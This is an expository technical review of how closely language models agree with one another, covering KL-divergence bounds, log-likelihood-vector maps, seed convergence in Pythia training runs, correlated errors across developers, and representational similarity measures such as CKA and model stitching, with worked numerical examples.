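Two models that are both close to the source distribution might seem bound to be close to each other. For ordinary distances this is true: two towns that are each 10 kilometres from a third are at most 20 kilometres apart. KL divergence does not obey this rule, the triangle inequality, but a related measure does. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities:

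TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

It runs from 0 to 1, and it equals the largest disagreement between p and q about the probability of any event, for example that the next token is a verb. In terms of this distance, with the KL divergence in nats, Pinsker's inequality is

TV(p, q) ≤ √(D(p‖q) / 2)

If two models are each 0.1 nats from the source, each has a total variation distance from it of at most √0.05, or about 0.22, so the two models can differ from each other by at most about 0.45. Some pairs come close to this limit. For example, if the source gives token A a probability of 0.5 and the models give it 0.287 and 0.713, each model is 0.1 nats from the source, but the two models differ by 0.43.

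The same limit applies to averages over many contexts, so we can combine it with scaling-law estimates of excess loss. Besiroglu and colleagues' fit gives a model like Chinchilla an excess loss of 0.16 nats per token, so two such models could still differ by up to 0.57 on average. The limit is proportional to the square root of the excess loss, so halving it requires reducing the excess loss to a quarter. The limit is uninformative for whole texts, because over 1,000 tokens it is about 9, and the distance can never exceed 1.

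The KL divergence between two models has no upper limit, even when both are close to the source. Suppose one model matches the source almost exactly but gives a probability of 10^−10 to a nonsense token that never occurs. Another model gives that token 0.09 and reduces its other probabilities proportionally. The source's divergence from the first model is practically zero, and from the second it is only 0.094 nats. But the second model's divergence from the first is about 1.8 nats, and it grows without limit as the first model's probability for the nonsense token approaches zero.

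Models close to the source are therefore guaranteed to agree only when their excess loss is very small. Real models could still agree much more closely than these limits guarantee if they make the same errors, but only measurements can show whether they do.

### Comparing predictions token by token

The most direct way to measure agreement is to give two models the same context and compute the KL divergence between their next-token distributions. Fehlauer and colleagues average this divergence over many contexts from human text and over pairs of training runs that differ only in their seed. They say the models converge when the average falls and diverge when it rises.

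Earlier studies often correlated the models' surprisal on the tokens that occurred, which can understate or overstate how closely the models agree. Two untrained networks both give every token nearly the same probability, so their predictions are almost identical, but the small differences are random and the correlation is close to zero. In contrast, if a model always gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a copy of it with a temperature of 0.5 gives them 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. The correlation is perfect because changing the temperature only stretches and shifts the log-probabilities, yet the KL divergence from the first model to the second is 0.19 nats.

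Comparing models token by token requires a shared vocabulary. If one model can predict "unhappy" as a single token and another needs two tokens, "un" and "happy", their next-token distributions cover different outcomes. Converting both to probabilities over bytes or words can make them comparable, but Fehlauer and colleagues compared only models with the same tokenizer.

### Log-likelihood vectors

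All language models can assign a probability to a complete text, even if they divide it into different tokens. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) uses these probabilities to compare 1,018 public models on 10,000 passages from the Pile, averaging about 972 bytes each. A model's log-likelihood vector lists the log-probabilities it assigns to the passages. Computing this vector for a model with 7 billion parameters takes about ten minutes on one graphics processor. The method requires no text generation, and most of the computation grows with the number of models rather than the number of pairs.

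Two of these vectors give an estimate of the KL divergence between the models. For each text x, let r(x) be the difference between the log-probabilities from models q₁ and q₂:

r(x) = log q₁(x) − log q₂(x)

The divergence from q₁ to q₂ is the average of r over texts generated by q₁. Since the probabilities of q₂ sum to one, the average of e^(−r) over the same texts must be exactly 1. If r is small, e^(−r) is approximately 1 − r + r²/2, so the average of r must be approximately half the average of r². The square of r's own average is much smaller still, which leaves

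2 D(q₁‖q₂) ≈ variance of r

If both models are close to the source, averaging over texts from q₁ gives nearly the same result as averaging over human texts, so we can use the 10,000 passages. The formula gives the same result in both directions because the two KL divergences are nearly equal for small differences. Researchers usually convert the result to bits per byte.

The example in the table, a choice between two tokens, shows when the approximation works. In both rows, the source and the first model each give token A a probability of 0.6.

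| Second model's probability for A | KL divergence, first model to second (nats) | KL divergence, second to first (nats) | Half the variance of r (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0051 | 0.0051 | 0.0050 |
| 0.99 | 1.18 | 0.46 | 2.11 |

The estimate is accurate to about 1% when the models are similar, but it is almost twice the larger of the two true divergences when they are very different.

The formula also shows how agreement depends on shared errors. Let e₁ and e₂ be the models' errors, meaning the log-probabilities they give to a text minus the true one. Then r is e₁ − e₂, and for small errors

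D(q₁‖q₂) ≈ excess loss of q₁ + excess loss of q₂ − covariance of e₁ and e₂

The covariance is positive if the models tend to overestimate and underestimate the probabilities of the same texts. If both models have the same excess loss, the divergence between them is zero when their errors are identical, twice that loss when their errors are unrelated, and four times that loss when their errors are exactly opposite. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.287 and 0.713, the errors are opposite and the divergence is 0.39 nats, nearly four times each model's excess loss of 0.1.

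### The size of the differences

Kishino and colleagues used the same passages to measure how much models differ in a range of situations. These are their median estimates:

| Comparison | KL divergence (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| One Pythia run, 1,000 steps apart, last 50,000 steps | 0.011 |
| One Pythia run, 1,000 steps apart, first 50,000 steps | 0.067 |
| Pythia 410M, different seeds | 0.12 |
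| A model before and after fine-tuning | 0.40 |
| A model before and after rounding its parameters to 8 bits | 0.44 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.48 |
| Random pairs from the same family | 0.95 |
| Random pairs from all families | 2.2 |

For comparison, they estimate that the entropy of the passages is at most about 0.71 bits per byte, which is the lowest loss of any model they considered.

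Two runs of the same design on the same data thus differ far less than two models from different families. Differences in size fall in between, and the values for individual pairs, again in bits per byte, follow a regular pattern:

| | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.28 | 0.52 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 1B | | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| 1.4B | | | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| 2.8B | | | | 0.21 |

The predictions of the models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters differ hardly more than those of two 410-million-parameter models trained with different random seeds. If each increase in size changed the predictions in an unrelated way, the divergences between consecutive sizes would add up to a divergence of 0.85 between the smallest and largest models. The measured value is 1.7, twice as large, so successive increases must change the predictions partly in the same direction. Movement toward the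 training distribution would produce this pattern, but so would any other steady effect of size.

The estimated difference between the models' predictions is 0.28 for the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models and 0.21 for the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models. In both pairs, the larger model is about two and a half times the size of the smaller. This is at best a slight sign that larger models are more alike, because there is only one run at each of the larger sizes and the effect of the seed is itself about 0.1 at 410 million parameters.

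The wider map of 1,018 models suggests that training data and development history matter more than size. Models from the same family cluster together, as do models specialised in programming, which assign relatively high probability to text from GitHub and Stack Exchange. The nearest neighbour of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model, at a distance of 0.19 bits per byte, is a 16-billion-parameter base model from the same company with a different architecture. The smaller model's chat version is further away, at 0.36 bits per byte.

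### Can we trust the absolute values?

The approximation assumes that r is small for a whole text, which is rarely true. Even 0.12 bits per byte comes to about 81 nats over a 972-byte passage, so r has a standard deviation of about 13 nats. The approximation can still hold if the difference consists of many small, unrelated contributions from individual tokens, because the variance and the KL divergence then both add up token by token.

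The formula fails when one model's advantage over another is consistently larger on some texts than on others. Suppose a larger model's advantage over a smaller one varied between passages with a standard deviation of only 0.07 bits per byte, perhaps because the larger model had improved more on code than on prose. Over 972 bytes, this variation would be enough for the formula to return 1.7 bits per byte, the value for the smallest and largest Pythia models. The same two models would give a higher value on longer passages.

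Another reason to doubt that 1.7 is the true divergence is that the 410-million-parameter model would then need at least 1.7 bits per byte to encode text generated by the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured a loss for the smaller model of only 0.85 bits per byte on recent web text. The value for 8-bit rounding is surprisingly high, since developers use it to save memory without changing a model's behaviour much. Kishino and colleagues found that this rounding shifted all the Llama 2 models in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 between the shifts, so its effect is at least partly a systematic difference between texts.

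Tests of the method mostly check whether its estimates are in the right order, not whether their absolute size is right. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models* used the token-by-token version of the formula to compare the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, which share a tokenizer. The estimates for individual texts had a correlation of 0.89 with the sum of exact per-token divergences. Across 287 models with that tokenizer, the correlation was 0.90, but this was with another approximation, which tends to overestimate the divergence.

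*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) provides a more independent test of the approximation. Eight instruction-tuned models each answered 10,000 prompts. For each pair of models, the average difference between the log-probability one model gave its own answers and the log-probability the other gave them estimates the KL divergence directly from its definition. This estimate and the approximation ranked the pairs similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. In a further experiment with 24 models and 1,000 prompts, the correlation was 0.83. Rank correlation compares only the order of the pairs, so it would not detect an approximation that doubled all the large divergences. The paper also warns that the approximation may be inaccurate for models far from the source.

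The estimate for models trained with different seeds, 0.12 bits per byte, is probably the most reliable. It is about 0.33 nats per token if a token covers about four bytes. Fehlauer and colleagues, who calculated the divergence exactly, list sample tokens from the middle of their ranking with values of about 0.41, presumably in nats. The two results are close enough to suggest that the scale is roughly right for models this similar. The estimate of 2.2 bits per byte is best read as showing only that those models are much further apart than models that differ in seed or are neighbours in size.

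We can use the estimated divergence between seeds, 0.12 bits per byte, to judge how much of their error two runs share. By the figures of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, the 410-million-parameter Pythia models have an excess loss of at least 0.37 bits per byte on recent web text. If two runs made unrelated errors, they would diverge by about 0.73 bits per byte, the sum of their excess losses. The estimate for seeds is about a sixth of that, so roughly five sixths of the excess would come from errors that both runs make. This fraction is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different texts and the formula is meant for smaller errors. But it suggests that these models agree mainly because they make the same errors, not because they are close to the source.

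Kishino and colleagues also found that a model's predictions stabilize while its parameters keep changing. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance a model's parameters had moved grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The divergence in its predictions grew only as about the 0.2 power of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps increased it by a factor of about 1.6. The exponent was lowest in the 410-million-parameter model, at 0.15, and highest in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, at 0.33, so the larger models were still changing in more lasting ways. By this stage, 1,000 further steps typically moved a run's predictions by a tenth of the gap between runs with different seeds. Each run had evidently settled near its own solution, and the falling learning rate made the runs unlikely to converge soon.

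### Four phases of agreement during training

Fehlauer and colleagues followed the agreement between seeds through the whole of training. They used Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, five runs of each, and compared their predictions for 4,662 tokens of the Pile's validation set. They found four phases:

| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | State of the models |
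|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost constant | All tokens have nearly equal probability |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Models learn how frequent each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Models begin to use context |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | Models get better at using longer context |

Models can improve while growing apart, as they do in the third phase, if different runs learn things in different orders. Suppose a text contains two equally common expressions, and the true probability of each one's last word is 0.9. A model that has not learned an expression gives its last word a probability of 0.1.

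| Stage | Excess loss of each model (nats) | Divergence between the models (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model has learned either expression | 1.76 | 0 |
| Each model has learned a different one | 0.88 | 1.76 |
| Both models have learned both | 0 | 0 |

At the first stage, the two models agree perfectly because they lack the same information. At the second, both are closer to the source, but they disagree because their remaining errors are different. They agree again once each has learned what the other had already learned.

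The final phase begins at about the step when models become much better at using distant context. Fehlauer and colleagues measured this by comparing the surprisal of a sequence's 500th token when the model was given the preceding 400 tokens and when it was given only 50. Other researchers have linked this improvement to induction heads, parts of a network that locate an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may also make training more stable. This is plausible, since every run can learn to copy from the context and copying gives the same prediction in each, but the only evidence is that the final phase and the improvement in using context begin at about the same time.

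Larger models reconverge faster. Agreement between the smallest models hardly improves after step 2,000, and they finish with about the same average divergence as they had before training. Fehlauer and colleagues conclude that a certain size may be necessary for different runs to learn a stable distribution.

However, models whose divergence returns to its level at the start of training may still have learned something in common. Untrained networks agree fairly well because they all give nearly equal probability to every possible next token. Trained models make much more definite predictions, so they have many more ways to differ.

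Learning rates are not the same for all the models, which could also explain some of the difference between sizes. They cannot explain all of it, because the three smallest sizes share one learning rate schedule and still differ in how far they converge. At 410 million parameters, the results may understate the agreement because four of the ten possible pairs include seed 3. This was one of the runs with loss spikes, and Kishino and colleagues left it out because it was unusually far from the others.

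A more serious limit is that the trend covers only a factor of about 30 in model size, so it would be risky to assume that it continues at the same rate up to hundreds of billions of parameters.

The four phases do not seem to depend on a single test. Agreement followed broadly the same course when the models chose between grammatical and ungrammatical versions of a sentence. The later phases also appeared in the MultiBERT runs, which use a different kind of model that fills in missing words from the text on both sides. Nobody can check the early phases in these runs because they have no public snapshots between the start and step 20,000. All the tests used English.

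### Which tokens models agree on

The average hides large differences between tokens. During the third phase, agreement on frequent tokens levels off at a high value, while agreement on infrequent ones falls sharply and ends training lower than it was before training began. The models disagree more on content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, than on function words, such as "the" and "of". In the 410-million-parameter models, agreement on nouns ends at or below its starting level, while agreement on verbs improves.

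Frequent words are often function words, so Fehlauer and colleagues put frequency, part of speech and model size in one regression. Frequency still had a clear effect from about step 256 onward, and larger models agreed more than smaller ones.

The runs agree strongly on tokens that are almost certain by the end of training. But among tokens with a final surprisal anywhere from 1 to more than 8 bits, agreement is about the same, so difficulty alone does not predict disagreement. In the team's sample, the tokens with the least disagreement include endings that the preceding letters largely determine, such as "ptions" and "oration", while those with the most include fragments in capitals, such as "LEY" and "OR".

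The disagreement on rare and content words is unsurprising because a training run includes few examples of each rare token, so the starting parameters and the order of the data have more influence on what the model learns about it. Larger models' advantage on rare words may be part of why they also reconverge faster, although Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that predictions improve more slowly with size on tokens that are hard to predict. Nouns, names and verbs carry most of a text's content, so two small models can have a low average divergence and still predict different content.

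### Networks of different widths

In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) asked whether networks approach a common limit as they get wider. They trained image-recognition networks and transformers, the architecture behind most language models, at a range of widths. They scaled the initial parameters and learning rates using the maximal update parameterisation. Under this rule, wider networks keep changing their internal features at a comparable rate during training. The consistency they found across widths does not appear under some other ways of scaling up a network.

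Most experiments used each training example at most once. Early in training, wide networks of different widths had the same loss and gave nearly the same scores to the correct answer on individual test items. How long this lasted depended on the task. On a set of five million small images, networks with a width of 128 behaved almost like the widest ones for a full pass through the data. On the larger and more varied photographs of ImageNet, a width of about 512 was nearly enough for four passes. Transformers trained on Wikipedia articles needed a width of about 4,000 to stay consistent for one pass. For comparison, GPT-3 has a width of 12,288.

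Later in training, the narrower networks fell behind, and wider ones followed the common path for longer. Vyas and colleagues used the widest network in each experiment as a stand-in for an infinitely wide one, which by itself would favor the networks closest to it in width. But the differences between successive widths also shrank as width increased, which supports the idea of a common limit.

A narrow network's shortfall relative to the widest network has two parts, variance and bias. The variance comes from the random starting parameters and is roughly proportional to 1/width. Training many networks with different starting parameters and averaging their outputs removes the variance but leaves the bias. For example, if the widest network gives the correct token a probability of 0.60 and three narrow ones give it 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, averaging the narrow ones gives about 0.45, and the remaining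 gap of 0.15 is the bias.

In the experiments, a single wide network performed better than an ensemble of narrower ones, and at small widths the bias was much larger than the variance. The bias was also larger on harder tasks. These results fit the rough calculation from the Pythia seeds, in which most of the excess loss came from errors that both runs shared.

Repeating the training data made the networks less consistent. When networks trained many times on the same 200,000 images, their results on those images did not settle to a common value even at large widths, although their results on new images did. When half of the labels in a training set were wrong, the networks clearly overfitted, and overfitting can also stop wider networks from doing better. The convergence that Vyas and colleagues describe therefore concerns fresh data, and developers who repeat their best text several times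 do not meet that condition.

### Shared errors and similar answers across developers

Most public comparisons involve models from different companies, which share only part of their training data, and usually look at final answers instead of probabilities. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models on two leaderboards and a job application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even across different developers and architectures.

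Raw agreement would be a poor measure here because accurate models agree whenever they are both right. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that adjusts for this:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions, by chance they will both be right on 81% and choose the same wrong answer on another 0.3%. If they actually agree on 85% of the questions, their adjusted agreement is 0.20. Two models with 50% accuracy have an expected agreement of 33%, so if they agree on 50% of the questions, their adjusted agreement is 0.25. The second pair agrees less often, but accuracy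 explains less of its agreement.

The measure uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options, not only its final choice. Two models that split their probability between the same two answers therefore count as more similar than their choices alone might suggest. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar errors.

This trend could arise even if the models are not becoming more alike in general, because accurate models make their errors on different questions from weak ones. For example, 10% of the questions on a test might have a wrong answer key or a trap that leads every model to the same wrong option, while errors on the other questions are random among three wrong options.

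| Pair of models | Both wrong | Of these, on traps | Same wrong answer when both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40% of questions | 10 points | 50% |
| Stronger | 15% of questions | 10 points | 78% |

Stronger models agree more in their errors simply because they answer most of the easier questions correctly, so the errors that remain fall on the same hard questions. Correcting for accuracy does not fully remove this effect, because the correction treats all questions as equally hard.

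Models also give similar answers to questions that have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked many models open-ended questions and compared the meaning of their answers by converting each one into a vector. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, nearly all the metaphors fell into two groups, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver.

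Oyama and colleagues had each of their eight models write ten answers to every prompt and measured the distance between the answers' vectors in much the same way. Pairs of models whose probabilities differed more, as measured by estimated KL divergence, also tended to give answers that were further apart in meaning. But the comparison covers only 28 pairs, and answers with similar meanings can be worded quite differently, so another model may assign them quite different probabilities.

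These results are weaker evidence than the comparisons between seeds that training on text makes models converge. Different developers use many of the same web pages but rarely publish their training data, so nobody can tell how much agreement a given amount of shared data produces. Some models also train on text generated by other models, which directly passes on particular habits. Models that answer questions have usually had post-training too, and if developers reward similar answers, their models will become more alike even if the base models stay as different as before.

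Models that agree with each other may share an error, or they may have correctly learned a common human habit. For example, people often compare time to a river, so a model that matched human text perfectly would often do so too. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to compare the models' answers with how often people choose the same metaphor when asked the same question.

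## Measuring the similarity of internal representations

Two models that make similar predictions may compute them in similar or different ways. To compare them, researchers run the same texts through both models and record one vector per text from a chosen layer. A layer produces a vector for every token, so they usually take the last token's vector or average over all the tokens. This gives one table per model, with a row for each text and a column for each coordinate of the vectors. A representational similarity measure turns the two tables into a single score.

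### Why the columns cannot be matched directly

The columns of the two tables do not correspond to each other, since a network's units can come in any order without affecting its output. Reordering is only one of many such changes. If the next layer multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix W, then for any invertible matrix M

W h = (W M⁻¹)(M h)

A network with activations M h and weights W M⁻¹ computes the same result as one with activations h and weights W, even though M may rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates. But where a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, usually only reordering and rescaling the units can leave the output unchanged.

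If the models differ in width, some columns of the wider one would not even have a partner.

Every measure therefore has to ignore some transformations. Ignoring too few makes networks that compute the same thing look different, while ignoring too many makes unrelated networks look the same. For example, a measure might count two representations as identical whenever a linear map turns one into the other. With 1,024 texts and a width of 4,096, each vector has more coordinates than there are texts, so such a map almost always exists, even from a trained model's vectors to random numbers.

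### Six measures

In the formulas below, X and Y are the two models' tables, each with n rows. Subtracting each column's average first keeps a uniform shift in all of a model's vectors from affecting the result. The size of a table, ‖X‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible:

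ρ₁ = max over a and b of corr(Xa, Yb)

CCA then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, which gives ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on. The usual score is the average of these correlations. Invertible linear transformations don't change this score, so CCA has the problem just described when the layer is wide and the texts are few. Two variants are meant to reduce the influence of unimportant directions. SVCCA keeps only the directions in which each model's vectors vary most, and PWCCA gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the original representation.

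**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** compares the models' tables of similarities between texts. In its linear form, the similarity of two texts is the inner product of their vectors, and the score is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The CKA score is 1 if the two models' tables of similarities between texts are proportional. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a representation doesn't change the score, but stretching it more in one direction than another does. Other versions of CKA replace the inner product with a different similarity function, which can put more weight on nearby texts. Distance correlation is a closely related measure that compares tables of distances between texts.

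**Procrustes distance** measures how far apart the vectors remain after the best possible rotation or reflection:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Q can be any rotation or reflection. If the models differ in width, researchers can add columns of zeros to the narrower table. Procrustes distance also ignores overall size if researchers first rescale both tables to size 1.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** comes from neuroscience. It computes the dissimilarity of every pair of texts in each model, for instance as the distance between their vectors, and then the rank correlation between the two lists:

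RSA(X, Y) = rank correlation of d_X(i, j) and d_Y(i, j) over all pairs of texts

RSA ignores any change that keeps the pairs in the same order from most to least similar.

**Nearest-neighbour overlap** compares only which texts are close together. If N_X(i) is the set of the k texts nearest to text i in the first model, and N_Y(i) is the same for the second, the score is

overlap = average over i of |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

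If each text keeps the same k neighbours, the score stays the same however much the distances change. A related measure, CKNNA, applies a version of CKA only to pairs of texts that are neighbours in both models.

**Spanning-tree overlap** is a recent proposal by You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* A minimum spanning tree connects all the texts with the smallest possible total length of links. One way to build it is to go through all the pairs from closest to furthest and link each pair unless earlier links already connect it. The result has n − 1 links. If T_X and T_Y are the sets of links for the two models, the score is

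overlap = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1)

You et al. designed this measure to capture global structure without comparing distances. For example, if four texts lie on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 6, linking each text to its nearest neighbour (k = 1) produces two separate pairs, whereas the spanning tree also links 1 to 5. But the tree always includes each text's link to its nearest neighbour, so the measure reflects local structure as well.

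The same team also made versions of both overlap measures that take account of distance. After dividing all of a model's distances by a typical large distance, these versions give each shared link the weight

exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ)

A link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other has a weight of 0.91 if τ is 1, 0.39 if τ is 0.1, and less than 0.0001 if τ is 0.01. When τ is very small, a link counts only if its length is almost the same in both models.

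All six measures need both models to process the same texts. *From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by describing the shape of each model's set of vectors separately, using properties such as intrinsic dimension and how strongly the vectors cluster, and then comparing the descriptions. However, two sets can have the same shape even if the models place different texts in corresponding positions.

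### An example in which the measures disagree

Suppose three models represent four texts as points in a plane. In each model the points are the corners of a rectangle.

| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1.1, 1) | (−1, 1.1) | (−5, 1) |
| B | (−1.1, −1) | (−1, −1.1) | (−5, −1) |
| C | (1.1, 1) | (1, 1.1) | (5, 1) |
| D | (1.1, −1) | (1, −1.1) | (5, −1) |

To compute the CKA of models 1 and 2, we multiply their tables, X and Y. XᵀY has 4.4 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, so the sum of its squared entries is 38.72. XᵀX has 4.84 and 4 on its diagonal, and YᵀY has 4 and 4.84, so each has a size of √(4.84² + 4²) ≈ 6.28. The CKA is the sum divided by the product of the two sizes, or 38.72/39.43 ≈ 0.98.

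The nearest-neighbour overlap with k = 1 is zero. In model 1, A is 2 units from B and 2.2 from C, so its nearest neighbour is B. In model 2, these distances are swapped, so A's nearest neighbour is C. The nearest neighbours of the other three texts also differ between the two models.

| Measure | Models 1 and 2 | Models 1 and 3 | Models 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
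| Linear CKA | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0.28 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| RSA, using distances | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Spanning-tree overlap | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |

Model 1 is more like model 2 by CKA and Procrustes distance, because their rectangles have almost the same shape. It is more like model 3 by RSA and the two overlap measures, because the same texts are closest together in both models. All three models are identical by CCA, because stretching the axes can turn any rectangle into any other. All of these results are correct, so a claim that two models are similar means little unless the measure is specified.

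### Model stitching

Another approach is to test whether one network can use another's representation. Model stitching connects the early layers of model A to the later layers of model B through a small trainable layer, often a single linear map. Researchers keep both models fixed, train only the connecting layer on the original task, and compare the result with B's own performance:

stitching penalty = loss of the stitched network − loss of B

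A small penalty shows that A's vectors contain the information B's later layers need, in a form the connecting layer can convert. The two models can differ in width because the connecting layer can have different numbers of inputs and outputs.

In the example above, a linear connecting layer could convert any model's vectors exactly into any other's, so stitching would succeed for all three pairs, including those with no nearest neighbours in common. Stitching can also fail between models with a high CKA. Suppose a fourth model is the same as model 3 except that the second coordinate is always zero. The CKA between them is 0.999, because almost all of model 3's variation is in the first coordinate. But the fourth model gives A and B the same vector, so if model 3's later layers depend on the difference between A and B, no connecting layer can restore it.

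Stitching in the other direction, with model 3 supplying the early layers, would work because model 3 contains everything in model 4. A stitching penalty therefore depends on which model supplies the early layers, whereas CKA gives the same value in either order.

The connecting layer may learn part of the task itself, since a linear map between two layers of width 4,096 has almost 17 million parameters. Repeating the test with an untrained network in place of A would show how much of the result depends on A's training. Even then, a small penalty does not show that A uses the information in the same way as B, or that A uses it at all.

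### What benchmarks have found

Nobody knows the true similarity of two networks, so a benchmark has to construct cases where the right answer seems clear. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 similarity measures on networks for text, images and graphs. Two of their six tests compare networks that differ only in their random seed, and check whether pairs with less similar representations differ more in accuracy or in individual outputs. Three others train groups of networks differently and check whether a measure rates networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. The groups differ in how many training labels are random, how reliably an artificial hint reveals the label, or how much the training examples are altered. The last test checks whether a measure rates layers as less similar the further apart they are in a network.

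The table gives some of the results for BERT, a model pretrained to fill in missing words and then trained further to classify film reviews. The columns for accuracy, outputs and layer distance contain rank correlations. The other columns show how well the scores separate the groups, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Accuracy | Outputs | Random labels | Hints | Altered examples | Layer distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
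| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Distance correlation | −0.10 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Procrustes, rescaled | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Jaccard (neighbours) | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Jaccard similarity, a variant of nearest-neighbour overlap, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of texts that are neighbours in either model. It was the best of these six at detecting differences in the use of hints, but one of the worst at detecting random labels. PWCCA ordered the layers perfectly but did poorly on everything else.

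No measure was consistently best. Across all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Small choices in preparing the data also affected the scores. Procrustes distance scored 0.49 on random labels when the tables were rescaled to the same size, and 0.86 when they were not. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey, reports that studies that tried to match corresponding layers of networks with different seeds also found no single best measure.

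The correlation between CKA and differences in accuracy can vary even between two language models. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, report correlations on the same film reviews of 0.48 for SmolLM2, a next-token model with 1.7 billion parameters, and −0.06 for BERT. Each figure is based on only ten networks, so part of the difference could be chance.

Khandait and Gerken also tested measures that combine several layers instead of comparing one layer at a time. Their version of CKA treats each layer's similarities as the probabilities of a random walk between texts, multiplies these probabilities across layers, and compares the results for the two networks. It raised the correlation with accuracy to 0.43 for BERT and 0.58 for SmolLM2. The choice of layers may partly explain this advantage, because layers spread across the network worked best for accuracy, while the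 deepest layers alone worked best for outputs.

Similar representations are weak evidence that two models will be equally accurate on text unlike their training data. For BERT models that differ in the seeds of both pretraining and later training, CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA had correlations of 0.15 to 0.24 with differences in accuracy on questions about antonyms, and of 0.02 to 0.12 on questions about numbers. The multi-layer version of CKA did better, but its correlations were still only 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numbers.

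Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation for language models. But they only compared networks with the same architecture and width as each other, so their recommendation does not extend to comparisons between models of different sizes.

### How width raises the score

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that many similarity measures give higher scores to larger models even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is width, and we can calculate its effect on linear CKA.

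Suppose X and Y are n × d matrices whose entries are all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The representations are unrelated, so ideally the score would be zero.

The numerator of CKA, ‖XᵀY‖², adds up d² squared entries, one for each pair of columns. Each entry is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. Its average is zero, but its square is not, and averages n − 1 after subtracting the column means. The numerator is therefore about

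(n − 1)d²

For the denominator we need ‖XᵀX‖². The d diagonal entries compare a column with itself, and their squares average (n − 1)(n + 1). The other d(d − 1) entries compare different columns, and their squares average n − 1 as before. The total is

(n − 1)(n + 1)d + (n − 1)d(d − 1) = (n − 1)d(n + d)

The same holds for Y, so the denominator of CKA is also about (n − 1)d(n + d). Dividing gives

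CKA of unrelated noise ≈ d / (n + d)

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so each text is similar to itself and to hardly anything else. The two tables of similarities therefore have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else, and they match closely even though the models share nothing.

Nearest-neighbour overlap behaves differently. If the models are unrelated, the k neighbours of a text in one model are a random choice from the other n − 1 texts, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1) at any width. With 1,024 texts, the null baselines are as follows:

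| Width of both models | Linear CKA | Nearest-neighbour overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2,048 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

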